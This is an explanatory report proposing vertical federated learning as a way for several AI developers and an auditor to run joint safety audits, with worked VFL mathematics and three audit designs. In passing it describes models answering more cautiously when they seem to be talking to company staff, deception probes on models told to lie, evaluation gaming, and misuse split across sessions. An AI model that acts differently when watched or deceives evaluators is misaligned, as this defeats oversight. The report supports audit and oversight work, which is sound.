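# Vertical federated learning as a template for joint safety audits of frontier AI models

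## Why would developers be audited together, and what stands in the way?

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets several organisations train one machine-learning model together when each holds different facts about the same people or items. Each organisation keeps its own data, runs its own part of the model, and sends the others only the resulting numbers. The parties to a joint safety audit of AI models would be in a similar position, with several developers who will not hand over their models and an auditor who does not want the developers to see its test questions.

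*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The set of frontier models therefore changes whenever someone releases a better one.

### What an auditor examines

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights, which stay fixed from one question to the next. When a user types a sentence, the computer combines it with the weights in many successive layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input. The last layer produces logits, which are raw scores for each word or word fragment that could come next, and the software converts them into probabilities. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much the model's error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training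 repeatedly computes gradients and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Most of what a developer has paid for ends up in the weights, so anyone who steals a copy of them has the model.

An auditor is an outsider who checks whether such a system, and the company behind it, is as safe as the company claims. Brundage and colleagues use the term to cover both verifying the developer's own claims and evaluating its systems and practices against outside standards, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a more modest role, in which an outside assessor may repeat or review the developer's tests, apply their own methods, or lend expertise that the developer lacks. The Forum says the assessor should receive only the minimum information necessary.

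The case for using an auditor at all is that full publication is not an option. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Demand for auditors is growing fast. Six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire one by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, though the pledge is voluntary. What they will be buying is less clear, since no settled standard exists for a rigorous audit, as Krywko found in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

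### Separate, repeated and joint audits

Most audits so far have concerned one developer, though the same auditor can audit several in turn. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has a team with employee-like access at Anthropic, and that OpenAI also signed an agreement with METR in November 2026. A joint audit, as the term is used here, differs from separate audits by the same auditor because its result depends on several developers' information at once.

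Suppose an auditor has 1,000 dangerous requests, and each of three models wrongly answers 50 of them. Three separate reports would each give a failure rate of 5%, whether or not the models fail on the same requests. If the failures coincide exactly, only 50 requests work on any model. If they never coincide, 150 requests each work on one model, and an attacker with accounts on all three can get answers to three times as many requests. No developer can tell from its own results how much the failures overlap.

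Brundage and colleagues favor auditing widely, partly because safety practices are hard to compare across companies without shared assessment, so a weakness common to the industry may stay hidden until something fails. They add that an auditor who has worked at several companies can spot patterns and pass on good practice, and that wide participation makes it harder for one company to gain an advantage by cutting corners. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also acknowledges that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

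But these are mostly arguments for repeating an audit, which does not in itself require new methods. A single trusted auditor who had tested all three models could find the overlapping failures with a spreadsheet. A joint protocol is worthwhile only when no single party is allowed to hold all the data.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry tacit knowledge from one to another. One remedy, borrowed from other industries, is to split the work so that each auditor sees only part of it. But if each auditor sees only one company, no single auditor can compare them.

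The developers also cannot simply do the joining among themselves. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an AI Evaluator Forum open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluation organisations should keep full editorial control and that frontier AI companies should not own or govern them. A rival developer does not meet that standard of independence, so it can contribute numbers to a joint audit but somebody else has to give the verdict.

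### What each side hides from the other

Even in an audit of one developer, both the developer and the auditor have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem exists when the information the developer wants to keep from the auditor overlaps with the information the auditor needs for the audit. The problem is mutual if the same is true with the roles reversed. Information here includes facts, procedures, access to models and datasets, and assurances, such as an assurance that a secret has stayed secret.

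A developer has many secrets to protect, including the model's weights, its architecture (how the layers fit together), its training methods and data, how it generates answers, and how its safeguards work. The developer may even prefer not to say exactly which version of a model it has submitted, since the version that sells best may not be the one that tests best. But the auditor needs much of this information. It wants to know which version it is testing, to try a version without safeguards to find the upper limit of what the model can do, and to examine logits, internals and training data.

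The auditor also needs to keep its test questions, answers and methods secret. If the questions leak into training data, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Questions about weapons or hacking can themselves be dangerous. And a developer that knows the scoring rule can improve the score without improving the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars carried software that detected the official test from steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and the model runs on computers it controls.

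A biosecurity audit shows both overlaps. The auditor wants logits because exact probabilities save it from asking each question many times to get a stable average. The developer would rather withhold them because they can reveal the width of the model's internal layers. The developer also wants assurance that the auditor is staying within the agreed limits. It could check this most easily by reading the auditor's queries, but those queries make up the test, which the auditor is keeping secret.

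Audits usually favour the developer. Auditors commonly send their questions through an interface that the developer hosts, and have only the developer's word that it doesn't record them. When the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model, they used a "semi-private" set of questions rather than risk exposing their fully private ones. Because audits are voluntary, the developer can walk away if an auditor objects to the terms, which leaves the auditor with little bargaining power.

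Some people will object to auditors keeping their methods secret, because open methods let outsiders check the auditor's work and a developer that understands a test can help run it well. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff said they could have helped it find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give most of this help by providing more access to the model and more information about it, though the auditor will have to rediscover some things. That seems right, and the extra work is worthwhile, especially when the developer would prefer the problems to stay hidden.

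The two overlaps also differ in kind. The auditor needs to learn something about the model, while the developer needs only an assurance about how the auditor behaves, not the questions themselves. A procedure that provided this assurance without revealing the questions would solve that half of the problem. A neutral intermediary who sees everything could provide it, if companies were willing to give up control. The hope is that a cryptographic or federated design could do so without an intermediary.

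Adding developers makes secrecy harder to maintain because more pairs of parties have secrets to protect from each other. One developer and one auditor form a single pair, while three developers and one auditor form six, three of them between direct competitors.

### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues classify auditors' access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, auditors send queries and read the outputs, sometimes including the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Queries can't cover every possible input, and black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as logits and some activations, and often permission to fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data. With white-box access, auditors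 can also view and alter activations, use gradients, and retrain the model towards an objective they choose. Each increase in access makes findings more reliable but also raises the risk of leaks.

An auditor can have white-box access to a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers, by running white-box tools through an interface. A joint audit would have to rely on a similar arrangement.

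Labels such as "grey-box" and "black-box" are used loosely, so an agreement between auditor and developer works better if it lists the actual numbers they will share. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs, prompts and records of the tools a system used, but not the model's internals. Brundage and colleagues class logits as grey-box in their glossary, but their lowest assurance level grants logits together with "black-box" access.

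Those AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how far a sceptical outsider can trust an audit's conclusion. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, logits, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
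| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

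Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become feasible during 2027 with heavy investment.

The levels rate confidence in a whole company, which limits what any joint computation could achieve. A flagship model may pass every test while no one examines a riskier internal version. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors "need access to people, primarily", and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Exchanging logits can't replace interviews, so a joint test of models could be at most one component of an audit.

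### Rows, columns and dishonest parties

Federated learning is training a model on data that stay with their owners. The owners can divide the data in two ways, as a small invented table shows.

| Customer | Income | Savings | Pages viewed | Past orders | Bought the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31,000 | 2,000 | 14 | 3 | Yes |
| Ben | 58,000 | 20,000 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Chloe | 44,000 | 9,000 | 27 | 6 | Yes |
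| Dev | 39,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | No |

Horizontal federated learning splits the table by rows, so the companies hold the same features for different people. One company has every column for Ana and Ben, and another has every column for Chloe and Dev. Vertical federated learning splits the table by columns. For example, a bank has the income and savings of all four customers, while an online shop has their browsing, their orders and the final column. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) also uses the example of a bank and a shop in the same city. The shop is the label party because it holds the answers that the model must learn to predict, and the bank, which has only features, is a feature party. Before training, they have to match their rows. For this, *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) mentions private set intersection,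 a protocol that lets the parties find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

An audit fits the column picture fairly well. Each row is a test question, each developer fills a column with the numbers its model produces on those questions, and the auditor, as label party, keeps the column of correct answers. The serious flaw is that each developer supplies the data used to judge its own product, so a developer facing a bad result has a strong incentive to falsify its column. The bank gains little by falsifying a customer's savings, because its figures are used to predict something about Ana and Ben.

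Cryptographers sort untrustworthy parties into two kinds. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it receives. For example, a developer might run the agreed model but secretly log the test questions, or an auditor might run only the agreed tests but then study the logits to work out the model's size. A malicious party also breaks the protocol. A developer may swap in a better-behaved version of its model for the test, or an auditor may use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

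AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor, so a protocol that is secure only against honest-but-curious parties might be enough at those levels. It could not support an AAL-4 conclusion, however strong its encryption, because encryption hides the numbers a company submits without checking whether they are true.

A developer can also follow every rule and still supply misleading numbers, because a model's answers can depend on who appears to be asking. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models answer somewhat more cautiously when they appear to be talking to an AI company's employee, though the effect was small on average.

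VFL is a worked-out method for combining columns of data that their owners will not share. Several developers and an auditor might be able to use the same division to test frontier models together while keeping weights, data and test answers private. It is unclear whether the result could be trusted, because the developers being audited would also supply the numbers.

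## How does vertical federated learning work?

VFL has two stages. The parties first find the rows they have in common, then train a model on those rows by exchanging numbers. In the example of the bank and the online shop, the shop is the label party and the bank is a feature party.

### Matching the rows

Only some of the bank's customers also use the shop, and neither company wants to show the other its customer list. To find the customers they share, they could each run their customers' phone numbers through the same hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code of fixed length, and compare the codes. *A Survey on Vertical Federated Learning* (2023) counts this among the methods that are not safe enough. There are few enough possible phone numbers that the shop could hash them all and use the results to decode the bank's list.

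Private set intersection avoids this problem. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which each side has a single number. The bank encrypts its number with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and sends it to the shop. The shop subtracts its own number, multiplies the result by a secret random number, and returns the encrypted answer. The bank then decrypts the answer, which is zero if the two numbers are the same. Otherwise, the bank learns only that they differ, because the random multiplier hides by how much.

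Repeating this for every possible pair of customers would be slow, so practical systems use secret exponents instead. Angelou, Benaissa and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Private Set Intersection with Applications to Contact Tracing*, describe a version that they built partly for VFL:

1. The bank hashes each customer's identifier to a number, raises it to a secret power, and sends the resulting list to the shop.
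2. The shop does the same with its own customers and its own secret power, and sends its list to the bank.
3. The bank raises the shop's numbers to the bank's power as well, and returns them.
4. The shop undoes its own power. It now has its customers' numbers raised to the bank's power alone, and can look for them in the bank's list.

This works because the order of the two powers doesn't matter. In a toy version, every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Suppose Ana's identifier hashes to 4, the bank's secret power is 3 and the shop's is 5. The bank computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and puts 18 on its list. The shop computes 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the bank. The bank cubes 12, which leaves 3, and sends 3 back. The shop then undoes its fifth power, which in this arithmetic means raising 3 to the power 9, and gets 18. That number is on the bank's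 list, so Ana is a customer of both. Real systems use numbers so large that guessing the secret powers is infeasible.

Matching takes little computing time. Angelou and colleagues matched a list of a million records against one of 100,000. Preparing the larger list took about three minutes on a small cloud machine, and everything else took about 40 seconds. The owner of the larger list can reuse the prepared version. If the bank shuffles its replies in step 3, the shop can count the shared customers without learning who they are.

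With more than two parties, someone has to combine the results. In *PyVertical*, an open-source system (Romanini, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2021), the label party runs the protocol with each feature party separately, works out which rows all of them share, and tells the others. The feature parties never contact each other and don't need to know who else is taking part.

Private set intersection reveals only the customers that the parties share, but even that may be more than a bank or a hospital can disclose. Sun and Yang (2021), in *Vertical Federated Learning without Revealing Intersection Membership*, therefore train on every row that any party holds and fill the gaps with synthetic features and labels, so that no party learns which rows the others really hold. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) also lists a method that adds noise to the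 matching result.

All of these methods assume that both companies identify a customer in exactly the same way, but their records of names and addresses often differ. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017) cites a census exercise in which exact matching would have missed 25% of the true matches. In the paper's system, each company scrambles short fragments of its customers' names, birth dates and other details, and a third party pairs the records whose fragments are most alike. In the paper's tests, about 1% of the links were wrong, and the resulting model was as accurate as one trained on perfectly linked data.

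### One round of training

After matching, the parties sort their shared rows into the same order and start training. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) set out the general procedure in *Vertical Federated Learning*. Each party k runs its bottom model f on its own features x and gets an embedding h:

hₖ = fₖ(xₖ; θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the weights of that party's bottom model. The feature parties send their embeddings to the label party, which feeds them all into the top model g, with weights φ, to get a prediction:

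ŷ = g(h₁, …, h_K; φ)

The label party compares the prediction with the true label y. When the label is yes or no, written as 1 or 0, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the right answer, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In practice the parties process customers in batches and average the loss over each batch.

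The label party now has to tell each feature party how to improve, without revealing the label or the top model. For each embedding it computes the gradient at the cut layer, ∂L/∂hₖ, which measures how much the loss would change if that embedding changed slightly. It sends each party only the gradient for that party's own embedding. The party then uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how to change its weights:

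∂L/∂θₖ = ∂L/∂hₖ × ∂hₖ/∂θₖ

The label party can compute ∂L/∂hₖ without seeing the bank's data, and the bank can compute ∂hₖ/∂θₖ without seeing the labels. Their product is the same gradient that a single company would get if it held all the data and the whole network. Each party finally moves its weights a small step against the gradient, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step:

θₖ ← θₖ − η × ∂L/∂θₖ

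The label party updates the top model in the same way, and the parties repeat the round with the next batch until the loss stops falling.

### A worked step

Suppose there are two feature parties, and the label party has no features of its own. Each bottom model multiplies a single feature by a single weight. Party 1 has a feature value of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so its embedding is 1. Party 2 has a feature value of −1 and a weight of 1, so its embedding is −1.

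The top model multiplies the embeddings by its weights, 1 and 0.5, and adds the results, which gives a logit of 1 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns a logit z into a probability, here about 0.622. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the logit is the prediction minus the label, which is about −0.378 if the label is 1 and 0.622 if the label is 0. The label party multiplies this gradient by each embedding's weight in the top model to get the gradient for that embedding.

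| | Party 1 | Party 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Private feature | 2 | −1 |
| Bottom weight | 0.5 | 1 |
| Embedding sent | 1 | −1 |
| Top model's weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient returned if the label is 1 | −0.378 | −0.189 |
| Gradient returned if the label is 0 | 0.622 | 0.311 |
| New bottom weight if the label is 1 | 0.576 | 0.981 |

The last row uses a learning rate of 0.1. Party 1 multiplies its returned gradient by its feature, −0.378 × 2, and gets about −0.76. Subtracting a tenth of that from its old weight of 0.5 gives a new weight of about 0.576. Party 2 computes −0.189 × (−1) = 0.189 and lowers its weight from 1 to about 0.981. The weights move in opposite directions because the two features have opposite signs, but both changes raise the logit. The label party also adjusts the top model's weights, to about 1.038 and 0.462. When the parties run the same customer through the network again, the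 prediction is about 0.677, closer to the correct answer of 1.

Neither feature party has seen the other's numbers. The label party has seen an embedding of 1 from party 1, but can't tell from that alone whether it came from 0.5 × 2 or 0.25 × 4. The label is less well protected, because in a network this simple the feature parties can infer it from the sign of the gradients they get back.

Real embeddings are lists of many numbers, and the label party usually joins them end to end before feeding them into the top model. Romanini and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They cut each image down the middle and gave the left halves to one party, the right halves to another, and the correct digits to the label party. The network learned to recognise the digits, though the researchers call the test a proof of concept.

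During training, the bottom models mostly learn to summarise features, and the top model learns what those summaries imply about the labels. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information each layer's output carried about the labels in networks trained on five image datasets. The most informative layer of the top model carried between 13 and 307 times as much as the most informative layer of the bottom models. The gap grew as more feature parties joined, because each then had a smaller share of the features.

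### Prediction after training

Horizontal federated learning produces one shared model that every party can use alone, but in VFL, as Liu, Kang and colleagues point out, each party finishes with only its own part. To predict whether a new customer is likely to buy, the shop needs the bank to run its bottom model on that customer and send the embedding, which the shop then feeds into the top model. If the bank leaves, the shop's top model will lack some of its inputs.

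The arrangement therefore works only if the parties keep cooperating and send honest inputs each time. The bank could send a made-up embedding for a new customer, and the basic protocol would not detect it.

### Encrypted logistic regression, split networks and boosted trees

The general procedure developed through several systems that differ in what the parties exchange. In 2017, Hardy and colleagues built a complete system for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer by applying the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the features. This sum, called the logit, is easy to divide because the bank and the shop can each add up their own weighted features and then combine the two totals.

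Hardy and colleagues kept these totals encrypted throughout. They used a form of homomorphic encryption that can add two encrypted numbers, or multiply an encrypted number by an ordinary one, but can't multiply two encrypted numbers. These operations can't compute the sigmoid function exactly, so they replaced it with a straight-line approximation. For a customer whose label is 1, the error "prediction minus label" becomes z/4 − 1/2. At the logit of 0.5 in the worked step, this gives −0.375, very close to the exact −0.378. At a logit of 4, it gives 0.5 instead of −0.018, so the system penalises a confident, correct prediction. The approximation is therefore accurate only when logits are near zero. Rescaling the features to a common range was enough in practice. Across nine datasets, the results differed from those of ordinary logistic regression by at most 1.8 percentage points.

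In each training step, the shop sends the bank its encrypted part of the error. The bank adds its own part and returns the total, and each company multiplies the encrypted errors by its own features. A third party, the coordinator, has the only decryption key. It decrypts the resulting gradient and updates the weights. The bank and the shop see the weights but not each other's data, while the coordinator sees the weights and gradients but no customer records. The encryption slowed the computation about a hundredfold.

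The companies can also work without a coordinator, in which case the label party holds the decryption key, as Li, Thapa and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Vertical Federated Learning*. The feature party adds a random number to its encrypted gradient before sending it for decryption, then subtracts that number from the decrypted result. Each round takes four messages instead of six, or two if the parties drop the encryption.

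Hardy and colleagues designed their system for honest-but-curious parties, which follow the protocol but may try to infer each other's data. The researchers considered this assumption reasonable because both companies want an accurate model. A developer under audit may not want one.

In 2018 Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues applied split neural networks to medicine in *Split learning for health*. In their example, a radiology centre has a patient's scans and a pathology laboratory has the same patient's test results. Each institution runs its own layers up to the cut layer, where the network is divided, and a server runs the rest. Training follows the general procedure, and the embeddings and gradients travel unencrypted. A split network can handle images and other complex data, but Angelou and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee of security.

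The basic split network requires the server to know the diagnoses. Vepakomma and colleagues also proposed a U-shaped version for cases where such labels must stay private. The server runs only the middle layers and sends their output back to the party with the labels, which runs the last layers, computes the loss and starts backpropagation. This way, the server does most of the computing without seeing the raw data or the labels.

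*SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) extended VFL to boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts customers by a series of questions, such as whether their income is below 35,000, and gives the same score to everyone who ends up in the same group. Boosting builds many small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

To choose a question, the label party computes two numbers for every customer. The number g is the prediction minus the label, as in the worked step, and h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) measures how quickly that error changes as the logit changes. The label party encrypts these numbers and sends them to the feature parties. A feature party can't read them but can add them up. For each question it could ask about its own features, it adds up the encrypted numbers of the customers on each side and returns the totals. The label party decrypts the totals and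 scores each question:

score = ½ [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

G and H are the totals of g and h for the customers on the left, on the right, and on both sides together. The constants λ and γ discourage needlessly complicated trees. A question scores well if it separates customers whose predictions are too high from those whose predictions are too low, because errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling.

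For the four customers in the earlier table, if every prediction starts at 0.5, g is −0.5 for Ana and Chloe, who bought the product, and 0.5 for Ben and Dev, who didn't. The bank's question about incomes below 35,000 separates Ana from the other three, so the totals of g are −0.5 for her and 0.5 for them. The shop can ask whether a customer has placed at least two orders, which separates Ana and Chloe from Ben and Dev and gives totals of −1 and 1. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the bank's question scores about 0.17 and the shop's about 0.67, so the shop's question is added to the tree.

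When a feature party's question is chosen, that party keeps the wording in a private table. It tells the label party only a record number and which customers fall on each side. To make a prediction, the label party works down the tree. When it reaches one of these records, it asks the party that holds the question which way to go. Cheng and colleagues call the method lossless. Adding encrypted numbers gives exactly the same totals as adding ordinary ones, so the trees are identical to those a single company would build from the pooled data.

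Current systems are mostly based on split neural networks or boosted trees, and the choice depends largely on the type of data. Trees suit simple tables, while neural networks suit text, images and audio, according to Ye, Shen and colleagues in *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024). *SecureBoost Hyperparameter Tuning via Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2023) describes SecureBoost as widely used, and a faster successor, *SecureBoost+* (2021), handles larger industrial datasets. Statisticians' work on VFL has hardly gone beyond linear and logistic regression, according to *A Bayesian Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Multivariate Reduced-Rank High-Dimensional Regression* (2026).

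Newer designs also try to avoid relying on a single party to combine everything. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) divides that job among several servers, which use secure multi-party computation to compute a result together without revealing anything else.

The split network is the closest fit for an audit of language models, because activations and logits are already lists of numbers that a developer could send in place of embeddings.

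### Few deployments, and few perfect matches

Several large Chinese companies use VFL commercially. Liu, Kang and colleagues report that WeBank, an online bank, works with an invoice agency to estimate business customers' credit risk. *Tree-based Models for Vertical Federated Learning* adds that ByteDance uses VFL to target advertising, that Tencent has linked advertisers with advertising platforms, and that Ant Group has announced a credit-risk product based on secure multi-party computation. But *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that very few VFL systems have reached real-world use, despite strong industry interest.

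To find out why, Wu and colleagues examined how well real databases fit together. Companies don't publish their customer files, so they used WikiDBs, a collection of 100,000 databases built from Wikidata, the public store of facts that supports Wikipedia. They treated each database as belonging to a different party. Comparing all of them with each other would have taken too long, so they drew 1,000 at random, which gives 1,000,000 pairs (1,000 × 1,000), and repeated this with ten different random draws.

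They counted two databases as a potential VFL pair if the databases shared a column or were linked through a chain of other databases with common columns. They then checked how many records matched exactly on the shared columns.

| What the two databases have in common | Share of potential pairs |
|---|---|
| No columns | 25.4% |
| Columns, but no matching records | 70.9% |
| Some matching records | 3.5% |
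| All records | 0.2% |

A full match is rare because both databases must cover exactly the same things and identify them in exactly the same way. Two hospitals in one city share some patients but not all, and two databases of houses may give slightly different coordinates for the same buildings. All 23 VFL algorithms that Wu and colleagues reviewed can handle a full match, but only six can handle a partial match, two can handle approximate matches, and none can handle databases without a common column.

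The 0.2% figure understates how useful VFL is. The definition of a potential pair is so broad that almost any two databases qualify, including many whose owners would have no reason to work together. A partial match is often good enough, since the bank and the shop can train on only the customers they share. Customer files also usually contain phone or account numbers, which match far more reliably than the names and descriptions in Wikidata. However, multiplying 1,000 databases by 1,000 also pairs each database with itself. Those pairs make up 0.1% of the million, so unless Wu and colleagues removed them, they could account for about half of the full matches.

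Still, the study helps explain why deployments are scarce. Researchers have mostly worked on the case where every row matches, while companies that want to use VFL will usually have to deal with missing or uncertain matches first. The study doesn't show that matching is the main obstacle, because Wu and colleagues studied databases and did not ask companies why they had not deployed VFL. They also mention privacy law, under which a single unsolved risk can stop a project.

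A joint audit would avoid the matching problem because every model would answer the same numbered questions. The parties' interests would be harder to align. Liu, Kang and colleagues observe that VFL partners usually come from different industries, such as banking and retail, and so have more reason to cooperate than to compete. AI developers, however, sell rival products, and each would benefit if the audit made the others look worse.

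## How would a joint audit be divided among developers and auditors?

Most parts of VFL have a counterpart in an audit. If each row is a prompt, the developers are the feature parties, the numbers their models produce are the features, and the auditor is the label party. Each developer's language model takes the place of the bottom model, and the top model is whatever the auditor uses to turn the developers' numbers into a finding.

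The general procedure needs two adjustments. First, the shop had browsing records as well as labels, but an auditor has only labels. Liu, Kang and colleagues treat this as a standard variant, in which the label party supplies no features and acts as a central server. Second, the developer's model has to stay fixed. In ordinary VFL, the label party's gradients change every bottom model, so an audit would no longer be testing the product the developer sells. Jin and colleagues (2026) have a version of VFL that would suit an audit, because it can train the top model alone and leave pre-trained bottom models frozen.

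A search of research papers, conference proceedings, company websites, news reports and AI safety forums, up to early December 2026, found no published proposal to audit frontier models through VFL. The closest forum post, *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, describes two parties signing a plan for a computation and sending their private data to secure hardware, which releases only the agreed outputs, but it doesn't involve training a model across the parties. The three designs below are therefore original, although researchers have already built or tested some of their parts.

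| | A: probe on one model | B: same prompts, several models | C: shared accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | A prompt and the model's reply | A prompt | A user account |
| Developers hold | One model | Their own models | Records of what each account did |
| Label party holds | Auditor: which replies are, say, lies | Auditor: correct answers or a scoring rule | A developer or outside body: confirmed cases of misuse |
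| Bottom model | Frozen language model, perhaps with a small trainable layer | Frozen language models | A small trainable model at each developer |
| Developers send | Activations, or a summary of them | Answers, logits or pass marks | Embeddings of account records |
| Top model | Probe | Usually a fixed scoring rule | Misuse classifier |
| Label party learns | Whether activations reveal the label | How each model did on each prompt | A risk score for each account |
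| Developers learn | The prompts, and possibly the labels | The prompts | Which accounts they share, and any warnings they receive |

### Design A: a probe on one developer's model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's activations reveal lies that its words don't. The auditor writes the prompts. The developer runs the model on them and sends the auditor the activations from an agreed layer. The auditor labels which replies are lies, then trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict the labels from the activations.

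In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried almost exactly this, except that they held both the activations and the labels. They used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters each, and about 5,000 transcripts per model. In each transcript, the model had to say whether a statement was true, and sometimes its instructions told it to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise got right.

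Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Probes given only the text of the prompt and reply scored between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on the model. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, while each layer further in added 0.01 or less. Activations also helped more than extra data, since 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92 and 3,000 transcripts without any gave 0.90. A developer could reasonably offer an auditor only that layer, though one of the four models, Mistral, kept improving with deeper access.

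The probes were much worse at recognising kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, a model facing a harmful request chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 there, no better than guessing. An auditor who trained a probe on lies the model was instructed to tell could easily miss lies it told without instruction.

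Design A may not need joint training. Because the language model is frozen, the auditor has no gradients to send back. The developer can send the activations once, and the auditor can train the probe alone.

Joint training becomes useful if the developer won't hand over raw activations. It could add a small trainable layer W that compresses the activations a into a shorter list, h = Wa, and send only h. If the probe has weights u, it predicts

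ŷ = σ(u · h)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The auditor returns the gradient (ŷ − y)u, and the developer updates its layer:

W ← W − η(ŷ − y)u aᵀ

The language model stays fixed, and only W and u change. This is real VFL. It exposes less of the model's internals to the auditor, but the developer now receives gradients that depend on the secret label y and could reveal it.

### Design B: the same prompts on several models

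In design B, the auditor sends the same numbered set of prompts to several developers. Each developer runs its own model on the prompts and returns the results. The auditor then matches the results by prompt number, for instance to see which dangerous requests more than one model answers.

The rows match because the auditor numbered them, but the columns would need adjusting. Language models split text into different tokens, as the four models that Goyal and colleagues tested did, so one model's logits do not correspond to another's. The developers would have to return something comparable, such as the probability each model gives to each of options A to D in a multiple-choice question, or a pass or fail.

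Someone also has to decide which answers pass. If the developers do this, the auditor has to give them the scoring rule and trust them to apply it to their own products. If the auditor does it, the developers have to send the answers, and a detailed answer to a question about weapons may be as sensitive as the question.

### Design C: records of the same accounts

The rows in design C are user accounts. Each developer has records of what each account's user asked its model to do, and some party has a list of accounts for which investigators have confirmed misuse. The developers match their accounts by phone number or payment details, and each trains a bottom model to summarise an account's activity as an embedding. The top model combines the embeddings into a probability that the user is misusing the models.

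Looking across accounts may reveal misuse that is not visible in any one conversation. *Magnet* (2026) describes an attacker who splits a harmful project, such as a ready-to-use phishing kit, into sub-tasks and gives them to separate sessions or agents. No one can reliably recognise a single piece as harmful when a model produces it, because its significance depends on what the same person obtains later. The label therefore applies to the account as a whole. *Magnet* concerns sessions in general, and design C extends the idea to sessions with rival companies.

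Developers already exchange some of this information by hand. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share details of possible attackers and signs of cyber-attacks under a voluntary agreement, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect customers who break their terms by copying a model through its outputs, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Neither account mentions a jointly trained model.

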